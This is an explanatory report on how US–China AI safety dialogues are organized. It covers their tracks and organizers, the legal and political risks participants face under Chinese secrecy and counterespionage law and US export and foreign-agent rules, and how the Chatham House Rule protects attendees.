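# How US–China AI safety dialogues are designed to protect the people who attend

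## What are these dialogues, and who takes part?

US–China AI safety dialogues are meetings at which American and Chinese specialists discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and how to reduce them. Topics include the use of AI for hacking or building biological weapons, the military use of AI, and systems that escape human control. Government delegations held a formal round of talks in May 2024. Universities, think tanks and non-profits run most of the other meetings, where experts talk in private and have no mandate to negotiate.

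Participants can get into legal or political trouble at home for what they say at these meetings, or just for attending, so organizers have developed rules to protect them. How well a rule works depends a good deal on the kind of meeting and who attends.

### The three tracks

Diplomats classify international talks by how involved governments are. In Track I, or official, talks, participants represent their governments, as they did in the AI talks of May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, according to Project Syndicate. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. No further round followed for two years, as Tsinghua University's Xiao Qian noted in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), an article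 on the prospects for new talks. The governments have since agreed to hold another exchange by November 2026, according to the American summary quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

Track II dialogues are unofficial. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), an organizers' guide written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses a definition from the literature on diplomacy, in which members of rival nations or groups meet informally to look for ways to ease their conflict. Participants may have close professional contacts in government, but everyone understands that they speak in a personal capacity. A long-running AI example is the dialogue on AI in national security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security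 and Strategy (CISS).

In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), the interviewer, Hass, defines Track II more narrowly, as dialogue between former officials and experts who have no government affiliation. This definition fits the American participants better than the Chinese ones, many of whom work at state universities.

Track 1.5 falls between the two. The talks are unofficial, but some serving officials attend, usually in a personal capacity. The third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, held in Beijing on August 25, 2026, covered AI, trade and political trust. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, lists government departments, local governments and think tanks on the Chinese side, but only the Asia Society on the American side. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) names no serving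 American official either, and both outlets relied on the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. If no American official attended, the meeting was closer to Track II for the American delegation.

### What unofficial talks are for

Much of the work is explaining each side's views to the other. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, told NPR that the talks show each side what the other thinks and how it is likely to react (KPBS, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, September 2026).

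Participants also need time to discuss vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean both safety and security. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records participants' agreement that the word does not correspond exactly to American talk of "AI security", which centers on cyber operations, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Without that discussion, two delegations could sign the same sentence about AI safety but understand it differently. Participants in past expert exchanges have also reviewed case studies and run simulations, and a contributor to China-US Focus considers the simulations especially valuable.

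Unofficial talks also let a government try out a proposal before committing to it. Sarah Beran was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council after Beijing suspended military talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. She told NPR that her side used Track II meetings to float ideas about the level and topics of renewed military contacts, then negotiated them through formal channels. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the contacts at their 2023 summit. Her example concerns military contacts, but the mechanism would be the same for AI. If an idea is poorly received in a Track II meeting, neither government has to retreat from it in public.

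In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has taken part in Track II talks on military AI, told NPR that this was possible only because of years of quiet Track II discussion. The timing is consistent with his claim. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published before the agreement, reports that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already reached the same understanding. But Shanahan is judging work he contributed to, and nobody can say what the governments would have done without it.

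Participants in the National Committee's dialogue said in 2025 that Track II was often "the only functioning venue for substantive exchange" on issues that official talks were not addressing. People who attend Track II meetings have a stake in that view, though the long gap in official AI talks makes it easier to believe. Kennedy makes a more modest claim, that the talks can gain time and lay groundwork but cannot make up for a lack of leadership. He adds that they need some support from both governments to work at all. Hass said he had met skepticism about Track II both while in government and since leaving it.

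### The organizers

The Safe AI Forum convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior scientists and governance experts from China and the West. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first two meetings, in October 2023 and March 2024. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes IDAIS as a technical track parallel to the policy discussions at Brookings. The public sees its work mainly through the joint statements from its meetings.

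Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS began their dialogue around 2019 and have met regularly in neutral countries. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, rather than either government, fund the dialogue. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes its survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust, because both governments recognize that AI could raise the risk of unintended escalation.

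The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit whose incoming president is Beran, has worked on policy exchanges with China since 1972. It convenes a Track II dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund, which met for the eighth time in October 2025. Its agenda includes AI, semiconductors and wireless networks, and participants have suggested creating a separate dialogue on commercial AI.

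CSIS runs several Track II dialogues of its own. Kennedy takes part in a wide-ranging one on economics that includes AI.

The Asia Society, a New York non-profit that works on US–Asia relations, took part in the Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing. That series began in 2023 and covers much more than AI. It is the only one of these five that falls between official and private diplomacy.

The latest published count of such meetings seems to be 12. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, attributes this count of Track II dialogues between China and the West to Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, but does not say when Concordia made it. From 2022 to the spring of 2024, there were eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues between China and the West focused on AI, and only two dealt mainly with the safety of frontier AI,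 meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of meeting, so the rise from eight to 12 is at best a rough indication of growth.

"The West" can also mean Europe rather than the United States. CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva-based mediation organization, held four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, summarized in Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There may therefore be fewer than 12 dialogues in which Americans and Chinese discuss AI safety with each other.

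### Who sits in the room

Most dialogues do not publish a full list of participants. The National Committee published one for its October 2025 meeting, and it gives a fair picture of who attends one kind of dialogue. The eight Americans included the National Committee's president at the time, a Stanford research scholar, a consultant on Chinese technology, a policy executive from a technology trade association, and people from investment firms and an insurance company. The delegation leader, Dennis Blair, is listed as a visiting professor at the University of North Carolina. He is also a retired admiral and a former Director of National Intelligence, so current job titles can understate how close a participant has been to government.

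The Chinese list is at least twice as long. It includes deans and professors from Peking, Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities, officers of the national semiconductor and electronics associations, and the head of an institute on AI development strategy at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. It also includes Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, the Chinese host of the Brookings dialogue. The group of people involved in these dialogues is small enough that such overlaps are unsurprising.

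None of the eight Americans came from a company that develops frontier models. The participants evidently saw this as a gap, because they recommended including AI companies in future dialogues and having leading laboratories and safety experts discuss loss of control separately. IDAIS draws more heavily on scientists, and its March 2024 meeting included several Chinese industry representatives. Across the China–Western dialogues of that time, though, foreign-policy and military experts outnumbered scientists and company staff.

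Track II regulars also seem more hopeful about government talks than people who have negotiated with Beijing officially. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from Track II and AI safety work to rate 12 possible topics for such talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials saw a better than even chance of progress on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to close security holes in open-source software, while the Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found his 13 respondents through his own contacts and their referrals, so the poll is only suggestive.

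Guest and colleagues also expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections than American ones on average, because the Chinese state probably has more political influence over universities and companies than the American government does. They also thought the Chinese state played a larger part in building advanced AI. Their example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a quasi-governmental body funded by the central and municipal governments, which was among the leading developers of frontier models in 2023 and had no real American equivalent in their view.

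As a result, a Chinese participant may have less freedom to depart from an official position, and foreign colleagues may struggle to tell a personal opinion from a government line. Guest and colleagues do not think organizers should exclude anyone for this reason. They point to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain discussed nuclear arms control from 1957 onward, even though the Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. They also list good connections among the qualities organizers should look for, because a participant whom officials trust can take an argument back to them.

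### Five protective practices and the main guide to them

Organizers protect participants with five practices. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else attended. A public-source limit restricts discussion to published information. This lowers the two risks that IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* describes: spreading knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, and revealing a country's or a developer's AI capabilities against a government's wishes. Participants agree on statements of principle instead of exchanging technical data. They meet in a third country. Organizers also specify whether officials may attend, in what capacity and with whose approval.

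Few meetings need to follow all five. For example, the National Committee's 2025 dialogue was off the record, but it took place in Beijing and ended with a published agreement that names the delegates.

The October 2023 guide by Guest and colleagues is still the fullest published advice on how to run such meetings. They wrote it for a dialogue on catastrophic risks from AI systems whose goals diverge from what people intend. Participants would come from American, Chinese and possibly other institutions, and most would be technical experts, with no official representatives. They think much of the advice would apply to other formats, but confidentiality about who said what, for example, might do more harm than good in talks between governments, because it reduces accountability.

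Their evidence has three sources. The first is published work on comparable events, chiefly Pugwash, but also the 1975 Asilomar Conference, where scientists suggested safety guidelines for recombinant DNA research, and a series of workshops on AI ethics between Eastern and Western participants that began in 2019. They found these cases through a literature search they describe as non-systematic. The second source is two handbooks by experienced Track II practitioners, who were mostly concerned with violent conflict, particularly between subnational groups. The third is their own reasoning and knowledge of AI governance, though they concede that they had "limited experience with safety dialogues in particular".

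Very little of the guide's advice comes from watching AI safety dialogues between Americans and Chinese succeed or fail, because IDAIS held its first meeting in the same month that the guide appeared. Guest and colleagues tell organizers to depart from a recommendation wherever the reasoning behind it does not fit their dialogue, and they take no position on some questions. For example, they are unsure whether organizers should keep participants' names from the public.

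The advice is also uneven across the five practices. Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House Rule, guidelines against sharing technical specifics, and neutral ground such as Singapore or Switzerland. They suggest that organizers consider a readout, which is a published summary that participants need not sign, and say less about negotiated statements. They offer the least advice on officials because they left official representatives out of their scope and found less literature on Track 1.5 than on Track II.

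## What legal and political risks do participants run?

Neither country appears to have prosecuted anyone for taking part in an AI safety dialogue. This is less reassuring in China, where courts hear cases involving state secrets behind closed doors. Laws in both countries could still apply to what participants say or hand over, and China also limits who may travel to a meeting. Participants run political risks too, since even those who obey every law can lose influence at home for talking to a rival.

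### China's laws on secrets and espionage

Two Chinese laws matter most, and both can affect foreign visitors as well as Chinese participants. The first is the State Secrets Law, which dates from 1988. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter that is vital to national security and interests, has been classified by legal procedure, and may be known only to a limited group for a set period. The categories include secrets about foreign affairs, economic development, and science and technology, plus anything else the national secrecy administration designates. All citizens and organizations must protect state secrets. The 2024 revision kept the earlier definition, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client note *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024).

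Officials have to mark classified documents, so a participant can usually recognize one. Spoken remarks are harder to judge. Under Article 25 of China's revised state secrets law, national or provincial secrecy authorities settle any doubt about whether something is a state secret. Under Article 53, the same authorities decide when investigators look into a suspected leak (NPC Observer, *Law on Guarding State Secrets*, 2024). A participant who misjudged a remark might therefore get an official answer only after making it.

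Article 36 also covers data that become a state secret when combined. An AI researcher might, for example, know several facts about chip purchases and data centers that together reveal how much computing power a state program has. It is unclear whether officials would apply the article to a conversation about such facts.

The 2024 revision added a provision on work secrets. Article 64 defines these as matters that government agencies and other "units" produce or obtain in their work, which are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if leaked. The October 2023 draft covered only leaks that would hinder an organization's normal work or harm national security or the public interest. The final law dropped those conditions and left the details to separate rules.

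Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* plays down the change, because work secrets mainly concern government agencies and related bodies, and a 2005 law already required civil servants to protect them. This should reassure a start-up founder more than a professor at a state university. The organizations that handle state secrets, which the law calls "units", could include a university that does defense research. A professor who helps a ministry draft AI rules might also learn work secrets without seeing a classified document.

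The second law is broader. Under Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a person can commit espionage by stealing, or by illegally buying or passing on, state secrets, intelligence, or any other information or object "related to national security or interests". The other party can be any overseas institution, organization or individual, including a foreign think tank, and no spy agency has to be involved. The word "illegally" narrows the offense somewhat, but the law does not define which materials relate to national security or interests, so an AI researcher has no list to check before a meeting.

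### Traveling to the meeting

Chinese controls on AI specialists are most visible in travel. Article 45 of the State Secrets Law requires people whose jobs give them access to state secrets to get approval before going abroad. Officials must refuse if the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. People who leave these jobs still face restrictions on travel and new employment for a period, and their duty of secrecy continues after that period ends.

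China's Counterespionage Law allows the authorities to restrict the travel of people who have never held secret information. The Ministry of State Security can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if it believes the person may harm national security once abroad. State security authorities at the provincial level or above can also stop anyone they suspect of espionage from leaving, including foreigners. The ministry can refuse entry to foreigners it believes may endanger national security in China.

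For years Beijing has limited foreign travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. In 2026 it extended these limits to private AI companies. According to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times in May, leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek must get approval before going abroad. Previously, some engineers only had to report their travel plans. Officials decide who needs approval based on a person's importance to the country, not only on seniority or employer. In 2025 the authorities advised top AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States but did not ban them from going.

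On September 15, 2026, China introduced exit bans for citizens whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The Commerce Ministry is among the bodies that can order a ban. The rules are aimed at technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, but a Kyodo report relayed by the Thai site RYT9 (2026) adds that it is unclear how officials will enforce them.

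Beijing has also begun telling some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children need approval to travel, even for short trips. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who expect officials to add more names over time. It is unclear whether this applies to the families of everyone under the earlier limits. The accounts of approval requirements rest on anonymous sources, and the industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions, so the number of people who need permission is not publicly known.

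None of these reports mentions AI safety dialogues, and the government's stated or reported aim is to keep technology and talent from leaving. But attending a dialogue abroad would require the same approval as any other trip. This makes it harder to include more people from AI companies, which participants in the National Committee's dialogue had asked for. It also means that a company researcher who does attend a meeting abroad probably has official permission.

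Americans face much lighter travel rules. No general law stops a private citizen from going to China to discuss AI. A 2017 government-wide directive requires people with security clearances to report unofficial foreign travel and, in most cases, get approval first. Retired officials who have kept their clearances therefore have more to check than academics do. If they violate the rules, they could lose their clearance and, with it, their consulting or advisory work.

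Chinese participants can also have trouble entering the United States. In 2019 The New York Times reported that American authorities had cancelled or put under review the visas of as many as 30 Chinese scholars and policy experts over suspected intelligence links. They included Zhu Feng, a well-known international relations scholar at Nanjing University. A scholar can lose a visa this way without having committed a crime, and may have no effective way to contest the suspicion.

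### Speaking

Article 29 of the State Secrets Law forbids Chinese citizens to bring state secrets into private contacts and communications. The rule would cover a conversation over dinner as well as a presentation. An institution can sometimes share state secrets with a foreign organization through an official procedure. The 2010 law required a confidentiality agreement with the recipient and approval from a central ministry or a provincial government department. The 2024 version refers instead to "relevant" state rules. Individual participants have no comparable right to disclose a secret because they think it would make the world safer.

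The law does not require approval for every contact with a foreigner, but Chinese employers can impose stricter rules. A university, for example, may want to know about a meeting even if nobody plans to discuss anything secret.

For Americans, the main rules on speech are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces. Explaining controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export. If the explanation takes place in the United States, it is a "deemed export" to the listener's country. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as an advanced chip. The rules do not apply to published information, but participants need to be careful about what counts as published. A conversation about how governments should report AI accidents would normally raise no export issue, but sharing an unpublished method for making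 a controlled chip could require a licence.

The legal risk also depends on who employs the person listening. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the Entity List, and linked it to the development of large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes. A year earlier, the academy had helped host the IDAIS meeting in Beijing. Because of the listing, anyone sending the academy goods, software or technology covered by the export regulations needs a licence, even for items that could go to most other Chinese institutions without one.

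The listing still allows Americans to meet the academy's researchers, sit on panels with them and discuss published research. But an American who explains unpublished technical work to an academy employee could be exporting technology to the academy itself. The same explanation to a researcher from an unlisted university might need no licence. An organizer who invites both researchers would need to limit technical discussion to what the academy's researcher may hear, or get legal advice first.

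### Handing over or receiving a document

Under Article 28 of the State Secrets Law, nobody may mail or ship a document or device containing state secrets out of China. Carrying one across the border, or transmitting its contents abroad, requires approval. The Counterespionage Law could also cover an unclassified document if officials decide that it relates to national security and that the participant provided it illegally.

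Penalties depend on how serious the violation is. Under Article 57 of the State Secrets Law, a violator can face disciplinary punishment and lose any illegal earnings. If the conduct is not a crime and the person is not subject to official discipline, the secrecy authorities press the employer to deal with it. Article 62 covers criminal liability. For a Chinese academic, a minor lapse is probably more likely to lead to trouble at work than to a trial.

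If a meeting involves state secrets, Article 38 also requires the host to take protective measures and tell participants what it expects of them. Track II organizers avoid these duties by keeping state secrets off the agenda.

Foreigners can get into legal trouble by accepting a document. Article 14 of the Counterespionage Law forbids anyone to obtain or hold state secrets illegally. Classification marks help visitors recognize state secrets, because documents that contain them must be marked and other documents must not be. But an unmarked draft policy paper could still contain work secrets or fall under that law's broader category. During a counterespionage assignment, state security officers can inspect a visitor's electronic devices if a senior official at city level or above approves. A laptop may hold notes and papers from other meetings, so the risk extends beyond documents received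 that day.

American export law covers email attachments and shared code repositories much as it covers conversations. Sending unpublished controlled technology to China is an export, and so is carrying it there on a laptop. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Receiving a document is less risky under American law, but knowingly accepting stolen trade secrets can be a federal crime, which could matter if an employee of an AI company handed over internal files without permission.

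### Signing a statement

A consensus statement contains little that a government would classify, but it publicly ties its signatories to a position. Article 35 of China's State Secrets Law requires organizations to check information for secrets before publishing it. A professor who signs as an individual might argue that the rule does not apply, but a cautious university could still ask to see the text, particularly if the statement lists the professor's affiliation.

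Former US intelligence officers have a similar problem. They are usually obliged for life to submit writing about their work for review before publication. This obligation could cover a statement on AI and intelligence, and if participants are still changing the draft on the last evening, there is no time to review it.

Critics of private diplomacy cite the Logan Act of 1799 more often than any other law. It forbids American citizens to communicate with a foreign government or its officials without authority if they intend to influence that government's conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat US government measures. The maximum penalty is three years in prison. As written, the act could apply to a Track 1.5 meeting where an American urges Chinese officials to change their position on AI or chip exports.

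Prosecutors have obtained only two indictments under the Logan Act in more than two centuries, in 1803 and 1852, and neither led to a conviction. Courts would also have to decide whether the act is compatible with modern free speech protections. Participants are far more likely to be accused of violating it in a hostile article or a congressman's letter than to be indicted.

### Reporting back

Chinese participants may have to report what they learn at a meeting. Under Article 47 of the State Secrets Law, a citizen who discovers a leak must act to limit the damage and report it promptly. The Counterespionage Law requires citizens to report espionage they discover, and to give truthful information when state security investigators ask for it. A Chinese participant therefore cannot promise that a conversation will always stay secret from the Chinese state, whatever the organizer's rules.

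Under the 2017 directive, Americans with clearances must also report contact with anyone they know or suspect to be linked to foreign intelligence, as well as some continuing relationships with foreigners. A single conversation at a conference would not usually count as a continuing relationship, but years of meetings and dinners with the same Chinese colleague might. Organizers encourage such relationships because they build trust.

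The Foreign Agents Registration Act could apply when an American takes an idea from a dialogue back to Washington. The 1938 act requires people to register if they carry out political activities in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign government or organization. An American who briefs Congress on her own initiative does not have to register merely because she heard the idea from a Chinese professor. It is less clear whether she would have to register if a Chinese institute asked her to lobby for the idea. The act's exemption for genuine academic and scientific work does not cover political activities.

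An ordinary participant now seems unlikely to face criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to reserve such charges for conduct resembling traditional espionage. A later attorney general could reverse this policy, and it does not remove the duty to register.

### Organizing a meeting in mainland China

Foreign organizers must follow China's law on overseas non-governmental organizations, which has been in force since 2017 and covers foundations, associations and think tanks. These groups need either a registered office in mainland China or a Chinese partner that files the planned activity with the authorities. The police, rather than a civilian ministry, run the system. In serious cases of unauthorized activity, they can detain the people responsible for up to ten days.

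The law also forbids people and organizations in mainland China to accept money from an overseas group that has not followed these procedures, or to act on its behalf. A Chinese professor who accepts travel expenses or helps arrange a meeting could therefore break the law because of a foreign organizer's mistake. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities can fall under separate rules, which gives a university partner an advantage over an independent foundation, but the government also gets more say over who can hold a meeting.

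### Enforcement and fear of enforcement

The closest Chinese cases involve exchanges other than AI safety dialogues. In July 2016 Chinese authorities detained Hideji Suzuki, who ran a Japanese organization for youth exchanges with China, and he served six years for espionage. He later said the case rested partly on a question he had asked a Chinese diplomat over a meal about a North Korean official's execution, which the press had already reported. Outsiders cannot check the full evidence, but if his account is right, he was not protected by the fact that the subject was already public.

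In 2019 Chinese authorities held Nobu Iwatani, a Japanese historian, for about two months even though he had traveled to Beijing at the invitation of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. China's Foreign Ministry said officers had found material involving state secrets in his hotel room.

Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat, worked on Northeast Asian security for the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization. China detained him in December 2018, nine days after Canada arrested a senior Huawei executive at the request of the United States, and held him for almost three years. Canada considered the detention arbitrary. For a dialogue participant, the timing is more worrying than the charge, because careful behavior offers little protection against being detained over a political dispute unrelated to the meeting.

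American enforcement has focused on documents, data and undisclosed ties. John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, received a four-year sentence in 2009 for illegally exporting technical data from an Air Force drone project. He had given Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to controlled work and taken some of it to China. The case shows that prosecutors will pursue an academic over unpublished data. But it is little evidence of how they would treat talks on safety policy, because it involved a funded weapons project and military export rules, which are stricter than those that usually apply to AI.

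Fear of breaking the law can stop people from doing things it allows. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the engineering association IEEE stopped the company's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It lifted the ban within days, once the department had clarified the rules. Organizers of AI dialogues who have less legal help than IEEE could easily make the same mistake with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and might never find out that they had been too cautious.

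The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, had a similar effect on individuals. Prosecutors charged several academics over undisclosed ties to China, then dropped some of the cases, including one against Gang Chen of MIT. In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 72 percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. Scientists who felt unsafe may have been more likely to respond. Chinese-American scientists are among the people best able to explain each side to the other, so their reluctance to take part would especially hurt these dialogues.

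### The charge of helping an adversary

Participants can face political attacks even without proof that they committed an offense. Guest and colleagues warn that observers may see American and Chinese participants as improperly dealing with an adversary, which could hurt their careers and credibility. Government officials may also think participants are trying to conduct foreign policy without permission. Either reaction could leave people who care about AI safety with less influence than they had before the meeting.

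The Pugwash Conferences illustrate these concerns. Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist, paid for the first meeting in 1957 and held it in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. He campaigned for better relations with the Soviet Union and received the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. Guest and colleagues, drawing on the historian Paul Rubinson, conclude that the conferences probably lost credibility in the United States because so much of their money came from Eaton, whom critics considered sympathetic to communism.

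In 1961 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee also published a staff analysis that treated the Pugwash conferences as an opportunity for Soviet propaganda. This suspicion limited the scientists' access to officials. Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided dealing with Pugwash because it feared being accused of associating with "communist stooges".

Some people ignored the Pugwash conferences' ideas because they thought the conferences too communist, and others because they thought them too anti-communist. Pugwash survived and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders, but the prize came after the Cold War, too late to help participants who had lost influence in the 1960s.

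Some American policymakers complain that the United States has to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue, as IAPS acknowledges. The objection is stronger against official talks than private ones, because a think tank has no tariffs or chip controls to give away. It could still apply if a government softened its policy to protect an unofficial meeting.

Environmental groups have already faced accusations of serving Chinese interests. In 2018 two Republican leaders of the House Natural Resources Committee wrote to the Natural Resources Defense Council to ask whether its work in China meant it should register as a foreign agent. An organization can lose money and donors over such a letter even if it is never prosecuted. AI organizations could expect at least as much scrutiny, because both governments connect AI with military power.

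Participants also have less political support from the current administration. KPBS reports that some told NPR the administration is less engaged with Track II than its predecessors were. An accusation of private diplomacy is harder to answer without officials who are willing to say that a meeting is useful.

### Influence and intelligence

A more serious objection is that the Chinese government may use these meetings to influence Americans or collect intelligence. There is evidence that it has used academic exchanges this way. *Spies and Lies* (2022), by the Australian researcher Alex Joske, argues that the Ministry of State Security used organizations such as the China Reform Forum to cultivate foreign scholars and officials and persuade them that China's rise would be peaceful. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that has held cybersecurity dialogues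 with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is widely understood to belong to the ministry.

This makes it unwise to assume that a Chinese participant's report will stay within a university, though it does not show that every Chinese institute in an AI dialogue works for state security. Intelligence officers might also care less about what an American says about AI than about who has access to officials, who needs money, and who might be open to a later approach.

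Guest and colleagues do not think it is possible or desirable to hide participants' identities from governments. If a dialogue is meant to get an argument to officials in Beijing, a participant who reports to them is doing part of what organizers hoped for. Guest and colleagues also argue that everyone gains when AI developers and officials, even rival ones, understand the dangers better. American experts have discussed shared risks with Chinese experts before, and with Soviet experts.

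This reply addresses the worry about reporting better than the worry about recruitment or manipulation. Organizers can keep secrets off the agenda, but they can't stop someone from inviting a participant to dinner six months later. IAPS recognized that attending might make participants more vulnerable to espionage, but it left the problem out of its 2024 analysis and said it would welcome research on it. There is no public evidence that an AI safety dialogue has led to a successful intelligence operation, but neither the victim nor the agency responsible would have much reason to publicize one, so we can infer little about how often it happens.

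Similarly, a colleague in Beijing could accuse Chinese participants of repeating American arguments for slowing China's AI development. Such an accusation would be more dangerous there than in Washington because China's Counterespionage Law refers to foreign funding and collusion.

### What organizers can do about political risk

Guest and colleagues recommend money from foundations that are not closely associated with a political party or with a particularly hard or soft line on the countries taking part. This responds to the problem with Eaton. It cannot satisfy everyone, since a critic can find a political motive in almost any large donor. But an organizer can avoid depending on one person whose views could draw attention away from the dialogue, and publishing the list of funders would make it harder to allege hidden influence.

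Organizers are also advised to invite participants with a range of views about the other country. If some of the Americans are known for their distrust of Beijing, critics will find it harder to dismiss the whole group as naive. Skeptical participants may also notice when an argument would fail in Washington. This protection depends on the public knowing who attended, so keeping the names secret protects participants from attacks but gives up much of the benefit of inviting a varied group.

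To avoid the appearance of unauthorized foreign policy, facilitators can make clear that participants represent only themselves, and keep discussion on AI rather than the whole US–China relationship. That appearance is harder to avoid when a meeting ends with recommendations to both governments, because people who did not attend may mistake the recommendations for a negotiated agreement.

Inviting people from other countries can make a dialogue look less like private diplomacy between two rivals. But most of the leading AI countries are American allies. Of the ten countries that had produced the most AI research when Guest and colleagues wrote, only India was neither one of the two rivals nor a clear American ally. Beijing might therefore see a meeting with British, Canadian and Japanese experts as more one-sided, even if Washington saw it as more international. Organizers could instead invite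 people from countries closer to China, though Guest and colleagues worry that fewer of them would have relevant expertise.

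## What does the Chatham House Rule protect, and from whom?

Organizers' most familiar protection against political attack is the Chatham House Rule, a one-sentence rule about what participants may repeat. It comes from Chatham House, a London think tank that the British diplomat Lionel Curtis proposed at the 1919 Paris Peace Conference. Chatham House's *Our history* dates the Rule's formal adoption to 1927.

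Under the Chatham House Rule, as currently worded on Chatham House's website, participants "are free to use the information received" but may not reveal the name or affiliation of any speaker or other participant. The Rule can cover all or part of a meeting, and any group can adopt it.

The earlier, stricter version of the rule that Chatham House (2001) published also forbade participants to mention that they had received the information at one of the institute's meetings. The current rule omits this clause, so a participant may say that she heard an idea at a US–China dialogue in Singapore. This makes the idea more useful, because listeners can judge what sort of people discussed it. It also makes whoever raised the idea easier to identify, because few people attend these dialogues. An organizer worried about this could restore the clause.

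### What was said, who said it and who attended

An organizer can keep private what was said in a discussion, who said it, or who attended. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may repeat what was said but may not name anyone who attended, including people who never spoke.

The rule also covers attendees' identities, which people often forget. According to the copy of the official guidance in Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024), the participant list should not circulate beyond the meeting. Organizers can sometimes name speakers in publicity, as long as nothing reveals, even implicitly, who said what. RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, the policy of the American think tank Resources for the Future, also treats attendees' identities, but not their remarks, as confidential.

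When the Rule is not strict enough, a meeting can be held off the record. Under Chatham House's *Code of conduct*, this means nobody may use the information for publication. Other organizations use the phrase differently. The Bilderberg Meeting, an annual gathering of European and North American politicians and executives, is known as an off-the-record forum, but its participants may use what they hear if they do not name the speaker.

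| Arrangement | Content of the discussion | Who said what | Who attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the record | Public | Public | Usually public |
| Chatham House Rule | Participants may use it | Private | Private |
| Non-attribution with a published list | Participants may use it | Private | Public, in full or in part |
| Off the record, as Chatham House defines it | Not for publication | Private | Up to the organizer |

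Organizers can mix these arrangements, as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations did in 2025 with off-the-record talks and a published list.

None of these arrangements stops a participant from using a technical idea at work. The Gordon Research Conferences, a long-running series of scientific meetings, are stricter. Participants may not publish or quote anything they hear without the presenter's permission, so scientists can show unfinished results with less fear that a rival will publish first. An AI researcher with an unpublished method would need at least that much protection, because the Chatham House Rule allows everyone in the room to use what they hear.

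### How non-attribution is meant to produce candor

Chatham House intends the Rule for people who feel unable to speak freely because others associate them with a government, party or employer. Suppose a researcher at a Chinese state institute thinks her government's plan for testing AI models would miss serious dangers. If a journalist might quote her, she has good reason to repeat the official position, because readers would take her words as the institute's view and her superiors would see them. Under the Rule, she can criticize the plan as an individual. An American who hears her can tell officials in Washington that some experts doubt the tests, and suggest a better test, without exposing her. If no one reveals her identity, she will probably say more at the next meeting.

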